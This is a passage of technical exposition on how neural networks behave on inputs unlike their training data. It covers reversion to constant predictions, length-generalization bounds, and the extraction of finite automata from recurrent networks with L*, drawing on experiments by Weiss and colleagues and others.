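So far the answers have depended on the details of each network, but Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) argue in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that predictions generally move towards one constant value as inputs move further from the training data. That value is often close to the best single prediction a network could make if it had to ignore its input, which they call the optimal constant solution. For a classifier trained with the usual cross-entropy loss, this solution gives each label a probability equal to its share of the training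 set.

They trained image and text models on eight datasets with three loss functions, and repeated each training run five times. To measure how far a test set was from the training data, they trained a small classifier to tell the two apart. Its score ranged from 0.5, when it could not distinguish them, to 1, when it always could. As the score rose, the models' predictions moved closer to the optimal constant for most of the datasets and all three loss functions.

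According to Kang and colleagues, training inputs produce internal vectors that line up with a few directions in each layer's weight matrix. Unfamiliar inputs line up less well, so the signal gets weaker from layer to layer. The output then depends mostly on the bias terms, the constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. In the networks they examined, these constants alone gave a prediction close to the optimal one.

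They also report exceptions. Adversarial images, which are altered to fool a classifier, moved predictions away from the constant. One kind of image noise did the same in a model that estimates people's ages. The model gave older estimates for noisier photographs, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. In both cases the unfamiliar input activated features that the network had learned.

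Other work points to the opposite pattern. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) reviews a proof by Hein and colleagues that networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, can become arbitrarily confident far from their training data. Beyond the last training point, such a network's output continues in a straight line indefinitely. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in transformers, behaves in much the same way. The paper reports a small GELU network trained on $x^2$ between −3 and 3. At $x=200$ it returned about 1,100, while the true value is 40,000.

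Rocha and colleagues hold that both findings are right in their own settings. They say networks drift to a constant if they have high-dimensional inputs, normalisation layers or outputs that must form probabilities, and diverge if they have low-dimensional inputs and unbounded outputs. This seems incomplete to me for accept-or-reject networks. Although a probability cannot exceed 1, the score behind it can grow without limit, which pushes the probability towards certainty and away from the training average. Hein's result is about this kind of confidence.

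*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) proves a version of the constant answer for tabular foundation models, which are transformers that take a table of labelled examples as input and predict the label of a new row. When a row is so far from the examples that the model's attention hardly distinguishes between them, every such row gets the same prediction. *An analytic theory of convolutional neural network inverse problems solvers* (2026) finds a different pattern in networks that restore damaged images. A formula that combines small patches of the training images predicted the output of a network trained on faces, even for images of other kinds, and the match was very close when the noise was strong. The network's outputs on unfamiliar images were new combinations of training patches, much as the one-neuron network's answer on bab combined a trained symbol weight with a trained state weight.

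For acceptors of formal languages, the evidence is indirect because Kang and colleagues tested images and product reviews, which have far more dimensions than a string of a's and b's. The one-neuron networks also show no drift. With $w=2$ and $u=0$, the hidden state is 0.964 or −0.964 after a string of any length. In recurrent networks, saturation can keep unfamiliar strings as far from the boundary as familiar ones.

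Even if the probability settles on a constant, the answer may still vary. L* receives only "accept" or "reject", and the usual threshold between them is a probability of one half. Weiss and colleagues balanced accepted and rejected strings in their training sets where they could, so the optimal constant would also be about one half. Tiny differences between strings could then flip the answer while the probability hardly changed.

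Their email network did not give the same answer to every malformed address. Seven malformed addresses came up as counterexamples during the extraction. The network accepted 25.net, 5x.nem and 2hs.net, and rejected the other four, including 9s.not and 0ch.nom. These seven are not a representative sample, since each one contradicted the automaton that L* had just proposed. The accept or reject labels alone also don't show whether the network's probabilities were near one half or near certainty.

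### What a constant answer does to the automaton

Suppose a network gives one fixed answer once a string becomes unlike the training data, whatever symbols follow. Then all the prefixes that reach that point have identical rows in the observation table, and L* merges them into one state. Since the answer never changes, every further symbol leads back to that state, which makes it an absorbing state of the automaton.

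In the 41-state automaton for the even-a network, all strings longer than twenty symbols end in a single accepting state that loops on each symbol. Strings of exactly twenty symbols with an even number of a's also end there, because the network accepts them and every longer string that begins with them.

If the fixed answer is "reject", the absorbing state looks just like the Dead state in the automaton for (ab)*. A network that has learned that bb breaks the pattern for good and a network that rejects anything unfamiliar could give L* identical answers. L* would then produce the same diagram for both, so a reader couldn't tell from it whether Dead stands for a learned rule or a default.

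Retraining could show whether the absorbing state comes from reversion to the optimal constant or from a learned rule. The optimal constant depends on the mix of labels in training, so retraining with many more accepted strings, but no new kinds of string, should turn the state from rejecting to accepting if it comes from reversion, and leave it unchanged if it comes from a learned rule. Weiss and colleagues trained their two bracket networks on mostly accepted strings, with 36% negative for one and 43% for the other, so the optimal constant for both was "accept".

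The extracted automaton can even consist of a single absorbing state. L*'s first table for the email network contains no address. If the network rejects every string in the table, every row is the same, and L* proposes one rejecting state that loops on all 38 symbols. Weiss and colleagues write that extraction could end with this single state, so they give the teacher one accepted and one rejected string to try at every equivalence query. For the email network, the accepted string was 0@m.com, which was the first counterexample L* received.

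## How far does the training data settle the answers on other strings?

Correct answers on short strings can determine the answers on all longer ones if the network behaves as an automaton and its number of states has a known upper limit. This follows from the theorem that two automata with $n$ and $m$ states agree on every string if they agree on all strings of up to $n+m-2$ symbols.

### From short strings to all strings

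Demaine, Eisenstat and colleagues (2011), in *Remarks on Separating Words*, trace this bound to the usual algorithm for minimising automata. The proof takes only a few steps. Put the states of both automata into one pool. For each length $k$, sort the pool into groups, so that two states share a group if every continuation of up to $k$ symbols gives them the same answer. At $k=0$ there are two groups, the accepting states and the rejecting ones. (If there is only one, both automata accept everything or both reject everything, and the proof is done.)

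As $k$ grows, groups can split but never merge. If no group splits at one step, none splits later, because a continuation of $k+1$ symbols is one symbol followed by a continuation of $k$. Until then, each step adds at least one group. The $n+m$ states can form at most $n+m$ groups, so splitting ends by $k=n+m-2$. If the two start states still share a group then, no string separates them.

No smaller number works in general. For example, a two-state automaton can accept exactly the strings of odd length, and a three-state one can accept exactly those of length 1, 4, 7 and so on. They agree on lengths 0, 1 and 2 and disagree at length 3, which is $2+3-2$.

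Suppose we know that some automaton with at most $n$ states gives the same answers as the network, but not which one. Any two candidates with different languages disagree on some string of at most $2n-2$ symbols, so the network's answers on all strings up to that length determine the language. Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, prove the same length bound for a learner that must recover the automaton from all labelled strings up to a given length.

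The number of strings makes this difficult. With 10 states, $2n-2$ is 18, and over three symbols there are $(3^{19}-1)/2 = 581{,}130{,}733$ strings of up to 18 symbols. Even over two symbols there are 524,287.

Knowing the target language helps a little. The even-a language has a two-state automaton, so a network whose automaton has $n$ states must be right on every string if it is right on all strings of up to $2+n-2=n$ symbols. The even-a network from earlier was right on all strings of up to twenty symbols. That would have ruled out errors on longer strings if its automaton had twenty states or fewer, but it had 41.

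A recurrent network running on a real computer always has a finite number of states, so it is a finite automaton. With 100 hidden units, each stored as a 32-bit number, it has at most $2^{3200}$ hidden states. The theorem then requires agreement on strings of up to about $2^{3201}$ symbols. The bound is useful only when the number of states is small, and training does not ensure that.

### Small samples that work for one algorithm

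Far fewer strings can be enough if the learning algorithm is fixed in advance. A characteristic sample for a language and an algorithm is a set of correctly labelled strings from which the algorithm returns the right automaton, even after someone adds more correctly labelled strings. If added strings could change the result, a teacher could encode the automaton in the choice of strings.

For finite automata, one can build such a sample from the same ingredients as the observation table. Each string in the sample is a prefix followed by a suffix. The prefixes are one string leading to each state, plus each of those strings extended by every symbol. The suffixes are chosen to distinguish all the states. An automaton with $n$ states needs at most $n-1$ suffixes, so over $k$ symbols the sample has at most $(1+kn)(n-1)$ strings. For 10 states and three symbols, that is 279 strings, compared with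 581 million.

For (ab)*, the strings ε, a and b lead to the three states, and the suffixes ε and b tell those states apart. The sample has 11 distinct strings, whereas the theorem requires all 31 strings of at most four symbols for three states. The 11 labels still rule out every other automaton with three states or fewer. The strings ε, a and b must lead to different states, which are all the states a three-state automaton has, so the labels on the extended strings determine where each transition goes.

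The 11 labels do not rule out larger automata. For example, an automaton that accepts bbbbb as well as every string in (ab)* fits them all. A learner that looks for the smallest automaton, or that merges rows as L* does, will never return it, but gradient descent does neither. A sample that is characteristic for a table-based algorithm therefore does not guarantee that a neural network trained on the same strings will learn the target language.

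Neither result implies that a trained network is a small automaton, even when a small automaton fully describes its task. *Warm Starting State-Space Models with Automata Learning* (Fishell, Kouteili and Santolucito, 2026) compares L* and a passive automata learner with state-space models, which are recurrent networks whose state changes linearly at each step. All were used to learn the behaviour of finite-state controllers from a benchmark. The state-space models needed orders of magnitude more data and failed to learn the controllers' state structure. Fishell and colleagues also prove that state-space models can represent such controllers exactly, but their construction feeds the current state back in as part of the input, while an ordinary network reading symbols does not receive that state as input.

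### Networks that turn into automata during training

Some networks do end up as small automata, and van Rossem and Saxe studied how. They used the streaming parity task, in which a network reads a string of zeros and ones and outputs 0 if the number of ones is even and 1 if it is odd. This is the even-a language with different symbols.

The network had a single recurrent layer of 100 ReLU units. Van Rossem and Saxe trained it on all strings of up to ten symbols, about 2,000 of them. They started from small random weights and made 1,000 passes through the data, using plain gradient descent with no weight decay. After training, the network's error was zero even on strings of 10,000 symbols.

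To see how this happened, they extracted an automaton after every training pass, treating hidden states that were very close together as one state. At first the automaton had few states and random outputs, but it then grew into a complete tree with a separate state for every training string, so the network was in effect memorising. Around the time the training loss reached zero, states began to merge. Once enough had merged for every transition to lead to an existing state, the error fell at all string lengths at once.

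The sudden change depended on the amount of data and on the size of the initial weights. Van Rossem and Saxe varied both and tested each network on 30 strings of 100 symbols. Accuracy jumped sharply from chance to 100% as the training sets grew and the initial weights shrank. Every network in this comparison had fitted its training set. So no single number of training strings settles the answers on parity, because the number needed also depends on the size of the initial weights, which has nothing to do with the task.

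Their explanation for the merging starts from continuity. Suppose two strings have the same target output and the network is already right on one of them. Gradient descent can correct the other by moving its hidden state towards the first, because nearby states produce nearby outputs. To make this precise, van Rossem and Saxe treat two nearby hidden states as vectors that training can move freely, and follow the squared distance between them. It ends at

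$$d^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}A + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{4}A^2 + B^2}.$$

The quantity $B$ measures how far the target outputs of the two strings differ, averaged over all the continuations in the training data. If the targets differ on even one continuation, $B$ is positive and the states stay apart. If they never differ, $B$ is zero and the formula reduces to $A$ when $A$ is positive and to zero when it is negative. $A$ is the initial squared distance minus a term that grows with the number of continuations $N$. For data like these, the condition for merging becomes roughly

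$$N\,G^{-\ell} > C,$$

where $\ell$ is the length of the shorter string, $C$ is a constant that depends on the architecture, and $G$, which is below 1, reflects the scale of the initial weights. More data, longer strings and smaller initial weights all favour merging.

The experiments fit this well. All 103,460 pairs of strings whose hidden states merged agreed on all future outputs. The hidden states of short strings often did not merge even when the strings agreed, so the final automaton had far more than the two states that parity needs. Standard minimisation then reduced it to the two-state machine. Networks trained on randomly generated automata with up to seven states behaved similarly, as did networks with tanh instead of ReLU.

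For parity, merging gives the right answer at every length if each state of the finished automaton can be reached by a training string of at most nine symbols. Each state has one output, which is correct for the training strings that reach it, so those strings all have the same parity. Adding one symbol to the short string gives another training string, so the next state also has the right output. Every transition therefore changes or keeps the parity correctly, and the automaton is right even on a string of 10,000 symbols because it uses the same transitions. Redundant states don't change its answers.

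This argument uses hidden states as well as answers, so it doesn't need the $n+m-2$ bound. It also relies on the training data covering every short string. If the data contain only prefixes of ababab…, the hidden states for ε, ab and abab can merge into one state, and those for a, aba and ababa into another. The network would then be right on prefixes of any length. But no training string has b after the first state or a after the second, so the answers on b and aa are as undetermined as they were for the one-neuron networks.

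Van Rossem and Saxe are cautious about transformers. In a transformer trained on subtraction modulo 96, they found merging in the attention patterns but not in the hidden states. A transformer also has no recurrent update that could return it to an earlier state. They cite other work in which transformers trained on parity failed to generalize to strings of arbitrary length.

### How long must the training strings be?

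Theorists have asked whether two transformers that agree on all strings up to some length must also agree on longer ones, the same question they have asked about automata. For transformers, the answer depends on how precisely the networks compute.

Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, prove that no computable length bound exists for transformers with two or more layers whose attention can count exactly. Their proof uses C-RASP, a small programming language for describing what transformers compute. Given a system of equations in whole numbers, they construct a program whose accepted strings encode the solutions, with the number of x's standing for the value of $x$, so the program accepts some string exactly when the equations have a solution. No algorithm can decide that for all equations, but if a computable length bound existed, we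 could decide it by trying every string up to the bound. The required length therefore grows faster than any computable function of the program's size.

Chen and colleagues had shown that this link is general. A class of languages has a computable length bound exactly when an algorithm can decide whether two descriptions in the class define the same language. Such an algorithm exists for finite automata but not for context-free grammars. They also gave length bounds for simple programs. For a program that compares the number of 1s in a string with a fixed fraction of its length, using whole-number parameters of size at most $T$, training strings of length proportional to $T^2$ are enough.

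If a transformer rounds all its numbers to a fixed precision, including those inside attention, a computable bound does exist. Yang and colleagues show that it is exponential in the size of the program, and that some programs really need strings that long. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* gives a bound in terms of the network itself. With $L$ layers and $s$ symbols in the alphabet, one version is

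$$C = \binom{rL+s}{s},$$

where $r$ depends on the number format. Two such transformers that agree on all strings of up to $C$ symbols agree on all strings. The reason is that, with rounding, each of these networks behaves like an automaton that can never return to a state after leaving it. A long string then has to settle in some final state, and a string of about $C$ symbols is long enough to visit every state on the way.

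That restriction also means the result doesn't cover even-a or (ab)*. The automaton for even-a moves back and forth between two states, and the one for (ab)* loops between Start and Open, so no network in this class can compute either language.

The same paper works out how string length trades off against the number of training strings when the strings are random. Its bound on the error at longer lengths is proportional to $1/(N\,a)$, where $N$ is the number of training strings and $a$ is the chance of at least $C$ successes in $K$ tries, each with probability $1/s$. Here $K$ is the maximum training length and $s$ is the number of symbols. With two symbols and $C=10$, $a$ is $1/1024$ at $K=10$ and about 0.59 at $K=20$, so doubling the maximum length reduces the number of strings needed by a factor of about 600. When $K$ is less than $C$, $a$ is zero and the bound gives no guarantee, however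 many strings there are.

Experiments on addition support the same conclusion. Yang and colleagues cite a study by Nogueira and colleagues in which models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters, trained on 15-digit numbers, could not add 20-digit ones. Training on 30-digit numbers did generalize to 60-digit ones, but beyond a certain point, more examples made little difference.

These theorems have little practical use as a stopping rule for L*, because the lengths are enormous and the proofs assume that the learned network fits every training string. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) studies a weaker guarantee, a training length beyond which two idealised transformers agree approximately. Still, the theorems explain why a perfect score on strings of one length may imply much about longer strings in one kind of network and nothing in another.

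### Simplicity as a ground for extrapolation

Several rules can fit the same data. To argue that training will find the one the researchers had in mind because it is the simplest, we need evidence that training finds the simplest rule and that the intended rule is the simplest.

Chen and colleagues prove that an ideal learner, which always returns the simplest rule consistent with its data, never needs longer training strings than the best possible learner. They acknowledge the gap between this learner and gradient descent, and say the learner is computationally intractable for general classes of rules.

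*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* uses a model closer to real training, called "guess and check", which draws random parameter settings until one fits all the training data. The network it finds tends to follow a simple rule, because more of a large network's parameter settings implement a simple rule than a complex one. In the resulting bound, the number of training strings still grows with the depth and width of the network being trained, but only in proportion to the width, whereas the bound for a learner that may return any fitting network grows with the square of the width. The guarantee is therefore stronger when a large network learns a target that a small one could compute.

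In *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity*, Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small network with three inputs and three outputs to copy its input at four corners of a cube. It also copied correctly at the other four. They then trained about a hundred more networks to copy at the first four corners but give other outputs at the rest. All of these fitted the first four corners, but each had a larger sum of squared weights than the original network. Ge and colleagues attribute the original network's correct answers at the other corners to its simplicity in this sense.

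Their theorems then assume that the true rule is the simplest one that fits. Under that assumption, a learner with a complexity penalty finds the true rule, and its excess error falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of examples when the next-simplest rule is clearly more complex. These results depend mostly on the assumption. The researchers chose copying as the rule, and copying is a very natural rule for a network.

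The assumption fails for the prefixes of ababab…, which four two-state automata fit. The target, (ab)*, needs three states, so a learner that minimises states cannot return it. Minimising weights doesn't return it either. Among the one-neuron networks whose hidden state settles at about ±0.964 on the training strings, the sum of squared weights is smallest near $w=0.70$ and $u=-1.35$, and that network rejects b and accepts aa. L* measures simplicity by the number of states, while training favours small weights or functions that many weight settings produce. These measures need not agree, and the target need not be simplest by either.

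### What networks do with ambiguous data

Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020), in *What they do when in doubt*, tested which rule training favours by giving networks data that several rules fit and seeing how they answered on other inputs. The networks, which read one string and write another, were LSTMs with and without attention, a convolutional network and a transformer. They trained each on the same tiny data set 100 times, changing only the random seed, and recorded the share of runs whose full outputs matched a given rule on every test input. This measure is stricter than the one in earlier work by McCoy and colleagues, which scored only the first term of the output.

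In one task the training set was a single example, a string of $l$ a's with a target of $2l$ b's. The network might have learned to double the length, to add $l$, or to always write $2l$ b's. The lengths of the test inputs differed from $l$ by up to three. The table gives the number of runs out of 100 that followed each rule.

| Network | $l$ | Double | Add $l$ | Same output | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
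| LSTM with attention | 5 | 0 | 0 | 97 | 3 |
| | 10 | 28 | 40 | 18 | 14 |
| | 15 | 83 | 15 | 0 | 2 |
| | 20 | 98 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| LSTM without attention | 5 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 96 |
| | 10 | 1 | 95 | 0 | 4 |
| | 15 | 65 | 7 | 0 | 28 |
| | 20 | 94 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Convolutional network | 5 to 20 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Transformer | 5 to 20 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

At $l=10$, runs of the LSTM with attention disagreed. On eleven a's, the three rules give 22, 21 and 20 b's, and each rule matched a sizeable share of the runs. At $l=20$, almost every run doubled the number of a's, although the example still fits the other two rules equally well. None of the rules explains why the favoured rule changed with the length of the example.

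A second task tested whether networks learned to count or to memorise, again from a single example, whose output was as long as its input. The LSTMs learned to count in at least 99 of 100 runs when the example had 40 symbols, but in none when it had 10. The transformer and the convolutional network wrote the same output regardless of the input in more than 90% of runs at every example length.

The third task came closest to syntax, where linguists have long asked whether learners prefer structural rules to positional ones. The four training strings each had one symbol in the middle and four copies of a symbol on either side, and the target was the middle symbol. A network could learn to output either the middle symbol or the fifth, since both rules fit these strings. On strings with shorter and longer sides, all 100 convolutional networks gave the fifth symbol. The transformer gave the middle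 one in 69 runs and the LSTM with attention in 30, and neither gave the fifth in any run.

Many runs matched no rule perfectly, so Kharitonov and Chaabouni also measured description length. They had the network predict a rule's test outputs a few at a time, retrained it after each batch, and added up its prediction loss on each batch. A lower total means the network learns the rule more easily. For example, on the counting task with 10 symbols, the LSTM without attention never followed either rule perfectly, but its total was about 49 for memorising and 88 for counting, so it was biased towards memorising.

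These networks generate strings rather than accept or reject them, and they train on one to four examples, far fewer than an acceptor normally would. But L* creates the same situation whenever it queries a string outside the training support. The labels fit several rules, and the network may follow one of them or none.

### Agreement across training runs

This suggests testing any single answer in the observation table by training several networks on the same data from different random starts and querying each one on the same string. If the networks disagree, the training data did not settle the answer, and the state or transition that rests on it depends on the random start of one run. For the (ab)* example, running the 14 queries on, say, 100 networks would take very little computation, but training that many would take a lot if the networks were large.

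Agreement across one or a few retrainings is weak evidence that the training data settles an answer. If 10% of training runs would give the opposite answer, ten networks still all agree about 35% of the time. By the same calculation as for a sampled equivalence query, 59 runs must all agree to conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of runs would give the opposite answer. If 100 runs agree, that bound falls to about 3%. A single retraining can still show that the data doesn't settle an answer, if the new network answers differently.

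Comparing two networks' answers cell by cell in the L* observation table is more informative than comparing the extracted automata. Changing one cell can split a state or merge two, so the automata may look very different when the networks disagree on only one string. Two runs may also yield the same small automaton only because the search for counterexamples stopped early in both.

When networks trained on the same data disagree about a string, the data does not settle the answer, but when they agree, the cause may be either the data or a bias they all share. Kharitonov and Chaabouni's experiments separate these two causes. After training on twenty a's, 98 of 100 LSTMs with attention output 42 b's for twenty-one a's, while all 100 convolutional networks output 40. A researcher who had trained only one of the two architectures would have found near-perfect agreement and might have credited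 the data with an answer that came from the architecture.

Shared bias can also make networks agree on errors. The bracket-counting LSTMs of El-Naggar and colleagues mostly drifted in the same direction on long nested sequences, so a vote among them would tend to produce the same error.

Changing more than the seed makes the test stricter. One can draw a new training sample by the same procedure, use a different architecture, or change the scale of the initial weights, which determined whether van Rossem and Saxe's networks learned parity. Any answer that changes was not settled by the data alone. But even if the networks agree under all these changes, their agreement is not evidence about the target language. Suppose one team wants (ab)* and another wants all strings of even length, and both train on prefixes of ababab…. Their training sets are identical, including the labels, so their networks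 will tend to give the same answers. If all the networks reject aa, that answer is correct for (ab)* but wrong for the even-length language.

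## Does the extracted automaton match the language the network was trained on?

Weiss and colleagues chose the target language of every network they trained, so they could compare each extracted automaton with its target. For small languages the two were often identical. For others, L* built automata with dozens or hundreds of states when the target needs fewer than ten, even though the networks had made no mistakes on their training and test sets.

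### Seven languages recovered exactly

The usual benchmark is a set of seven languages over 0 and 1 that Tomita published in 1982. The second is (10)*, which is the earlier example (ab)* with different symbols. The fourth contains every string without 000, and the fifth every string with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. Each of the seven can be recognized by an automaton with at most five states.

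For the extended version of their paper, Weiss and colleagues trained one GRU (a gated recurrent network, simpler than an LSTM) on each of the seven languages, using 5,000 strings of 1 to 100 symbols. All but one of the networks quickly reached perfect scores. The network for the sixth language, in which the numbers of 0s and 1s differ by a multiple of three, got stuck at 78%, so they retrained until one scored perfectly. L* then recovered the exact target automaton from each of the seven networks in under a second.

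The 2018 version reports the same result for seven larger networks. One of them, the network for the sixth language, was wrong on 0.06% of its validation strings, but the extraction still returned the exact target. This supports reading the automaton as the target language without the network's errors. However, the equivalence query must have accepted an automaton that differs from the network, because its search missed those errors.

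### Random languages and 180 networks

To test harder languages, Weiss and colleagues generated 30 automata at random and trained six networks on each, an LSTM and a GRU at each of three sizes (50, 100 and 500 hidden units). They again used strings of 1 to 100 symbols, and they stopped any extraction that had not finished after 30 seconds. Each number below is an average over ten networks.

| Target | Hidden units | LSTM accuracy | States extracted from LSTM | GRU accuracy | States extracted from GRU |
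|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 states, 3 symbols | 50 | 100% | 10.8 | 100% | 5.0 |
| | 100 | 100% | 5.0 | 100% | 5.0 |
| | 500 | 100% | 5.0 | 100% | 5.0 |
| 5 states, 5 symbols | 50 | 99% | 19.9 | 100% | 11.8 |
| | 100 | 100% | 6.6 | 100% | 5.0 |
| | 500 | 100% | 5.0 | 100% | 4.9 |
| 10 states, 3 symbols | 50 | 91% | 67.8 | 94% | 76.2 |
| | 100 | 99% | 23.4 | 100% | 23.3 |
| | 500 | 100% | 10.0 | 100% | 10.0 |

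L* extracted automata of almost exactly the target's size from the largest networks, but not from many of the smaller ones, including some whose accuracy rounded to 100%. L* always proposes the smallest automaton that fits the network's answers, so it can't exceed five states if those answers all match a five-state target. If it extracts eleven states from a network trained on such a target, the network must have misclassified at least one of the strings L* queried.

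One possible source of such errors is how the researchers sampled the training strings. Their procedure favoured symbols that kept as many of the target automaton's states reachable as possible, which delays entry into a dead state. Strings that enter a dead state early were therefore rare in training, but L* queries them from the start.

In the 2018 paper, Weiss and colleagues report 54 similar extractions. The automaton was identical to the target in 36 of them, too small in two and too large in 16, with up to 155 states for a ten-state target. One automaton had 150 states for a five-state target, although the network agreed with that target on at least 99.9% of random strings of up to 28 symbols. The 145 extra states described the network's behavior on the remaining strings, about one in a thousand or fewer.

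Networks that had learned their language badly gave much larger automata. Weiss and colleagues trained 40 networks on random languages with ten states and ten symbols, and the networks averaged 74% to 79% accuracy on their test sets. With 50 seconds per extraction, the automata averaged 113 to 141 states. With 1,000 seconds they averaged 728 to 830, but their agreement with the networks on the training strings rose by only about five points, to between 82% and 90%. The GRUs with 100 hidden units agreed with their ten-state targets on 79% of test strings and with their 780-state automata on 82% of training strings, so the extra 770 states improved agreement very little. L* spent most of the added time filling in its table after a few more counterexamples.

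### What agreement at 1,000 symbols shows

In every group of networks with an average accuracy of 100%, the extracted automata agreed with their networks on 100% of random strings, to the nearest percent, at lengths of 10, 50, 100 and 1,000 symbols. The longest strings are ten times as long as any training string. If the networks' answers had drifted with length, as the bracket-counting LSTMs' answers did, the agreement would have fallen. This is good evidence that an unfamiliar length alone need not make a network's answers arbitrary. If a network and an automaton agree on all 1,000 random strings of a given length, they disagree on at most about 0.3% of strings of that length, with 95% confidence.

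However, random strings miss some kinds of error. Only one of the 1,024 strings of ten a's and b's belongs to (ab)*, so a one-state automaton that rejects everything agrees with a perfect (ab)* network on 99.9% of them. At 1,000 symbols, the two disagree on only one of the $2^{1000}$ strings. The same automaton would score almost perfectly at that length on five of Tomita's seven languages, because nearly every long random string falls outside them.

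The random languages were a fairer test. When Weiss and colleagues switched off the steps that keep the search from stopping too early, most extractions ended with an automaton of about two states. These automata agreed with their networks on only 54% to 74% of random strings, so 100% agreement on these languages is a real achievement. But the scores were nearly the same for strings of 10 symbols as for strings of 1,000. A random string moves the network and the automaton from state to state. After a few dozen symbols, the chance that they are in any given pair of states has usually stopped changing, so longer strings test the same pairs again.

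Random strings are least useful for languages with nesting. Weiss and colleagues compared their search through the hidden states with a search that drew random strings, using networks trained on balanced brackets. In 400 seconds, the random search led L* to automata that handled two levels of nesting for the GRU and three for the LSTM, while the hidden-state search reached eight levels for both.

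### Networks with perfect scores and the wrong language

The clearest case against the target reading is an LSTM that Weiss and colleagues trained to recognize strings that contain the digits 1 to 5 in order, with repeats allowed and lower-case letters anywhere. The smallest automaton for this language has seven states. The LSTM correctly classified all 20,000 training strings, half of them in the language, and 2,000 test strings.

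After 9.5 seconds L* proposed exactly the target automaton. The search found a counterexample 85 seconds later: the network accepts aca11, which has no 2, 3, 4 or 5. Twelve more counterexamples followed, and all thirteen consist of two to four letters followed by 11. The network accepts five of them, including blw11 and pgl11, and rejects the other eight, including dnm11 and hu11. No simple rule separates the two groups, so L* kept adding states and had 118 when time ran out. With the 30-second limit used in the random-language experiments, this run would have ended with the target automaton.

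The 118-state automaton agrees with the network on the whole training set and on more than 99.9% of random strings at each length tested. The seven-state target also agrees with the network on the whole training set, and on the whole test set. The two automata differ on a family of short strings that neither the test set nor the random strings covered well, so samples of this kind cannot distinguish them.

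A second network learned to recognise simple lists such as `[S,N,T]`, where each letter stands for a kind of value. It also had perfect scores. A six-state automaton can recognise its target language, but L* had reached 441 states after 400 seconds. The network wrongly accepts the unclosed lists `[T,0,T,` and `[S,N,0,`, but correctly rejects `[N,0,` and `[T,S,`.

In the email case, the automaton did poorly even on the training strings. The network classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly, yet it accepts malformed addresses such as 25.net. After 178 seconds, L* proposed an automaton with 134 states. It fitted every answer the network had given L*, but agreed with the network on the training set at close to chance. Half of that set consists of addresses, so a single state that rejects everything would have agreed about as often.

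The number of symbols helps explain this. With 38 symbols, 134 states have 5,092 outgoing transitions, and L* must query the network on at least one string for each. Nearly all of those strings are malformed, as were all but one of the counterexamples, so L* learned very little about how the network classifies valid addresses.

The small automaton for the target language matches the network perfectly on the training and test strings. L* did not find it because the network's answers on other strings contradicted it. Weiss and colleagues suspect that the network's behaviour was too complicated for any small automaton to capture, which may be true over all possible strings.

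The GRU trained on balanced brackets made a similar mistake on the ninth counterexample, an unbalanced string that it accepted. It had classified the first eight correctly, accepting the balanced strings and rejecting the only unbalanced one, )). After the ninth, L*'s automaton no longer matched the language of balanced brackets up to any fixed depth, although it still agreed with the network on 99.98% of the training strings. The random search never found this error.

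Like 25.net, several of these strings are rare rather than unfamiliar by the strict definition. The training brackets were nested up to eleven levels deep, and the researchers made negative examples by slightly altering balanced strings, so they could have produced an unbalanced string like this one. If they edited the digit strings as they edited the email addresses, deleting four characters from aca112345 would give aca11. A perfect score on thousands of examples did not rule out errors inside or outside the training support.

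### Networks that saw only correct strings

The networks in the cases above learned from both correct and incorrect strings. Weiss and colleagues built acceptors from next-symbol predictors by applying a cut-off to the predicted probabilities. For these acceptors, every incorrect string is outside the training support.

They trained an LSTM on $a^nb^n$ with 5,000 samples that averaged 50 symbols, so a typical $n$ was about 25. L* proposed a series of automata that were correct for larger and larger $n$, up to 20, before the 400-second time limit ran out. An automaton that is correct up to $n$ needs $2n+2$ states, so the last one needed 42. Each new proposal took longer, and the final ones took between 46 and 63 seconds. The limit of 20 comes from the running time of L*, not from the network or the target language, and the target is clear from the series as a whole. Yellin and Weiss later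 used this idea to infer context-free grammars, which can describe nesting of any depth, from the series of automata that L* proposes.

A GRU trained on three kinds of brackets, with the neutral symbols a, b and c between them, started in the same way. After 128 seconds L* had a 26-state automaton that handled many correct nestings up to three levels deep. One more counterexample expanded it to 47 states. Both the new automaton and the network accept [([a]]), although the two outer pairs of brackets close in the wrong order. Weiss and colleagues traced the mistake to the neutral symbol, which at that point leaves the state unchanged in the 26-state automaton, as it should, but leads to a different state in the 47-state one. The training set could not have contained this string, and nothing in the set trained the network to reject it.

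They then extracted from the same network again, this time checking L*'s proposed automata only against strings of up to ten symbols drawn from the network's own predictions. The last automaton accepts ]]]}, which the network rejects and the target language excludes, so this error comes from L*'s own generalisation. The network's predictions mostly produce well-formed strings, and it accepted 20 of the 23 counterexamples found this way, so the check was unlikely to try a string that opens with a closing bracket. In the first extraction, the search through hidden states had found the mismatched pair [} as its third counterexample.

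A variant that allowed samples of up to 100 symbols did worse. Its first counterexample had 57 symbols, and L* never proposed a second automaton.

### Does a large automaton mean a complicated network?

Weiss and colleagues argue that every state in the final automaton is "justified by concrete input to the network", and that a large automaton therefore reflects complexity in the network itself. The argument is sound within limits, because L* never proposes more states than the smallest automaton for the network language has. Methods that divide the hidden states in advance lack this guarantee, because a bad division can create states that the network's answers do not require. Because of this guarantee, the 118 states also prove that the network did not learn the digit language.

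The guarantee covers the number of states, not the automaton's answers. Every state of the automaton that accepts ]]]} is backed by inputs, but there is no input that justifies accepting that string. In the email case, L* had inputs to justify 134 states, yet the automaton predicted the network's behaviour on its training set hardly better than chance.

The justifying inputs also need not resemble anything the network met in training. In the (ab)* example, the Dead state is justified only by strings outside the support. The complexity may also matter very little in practice, as with the 145 extra states for one string in a thousand. Weiss and colleagues call some of this complexity "noise" and list ways of overcoming it as future work.

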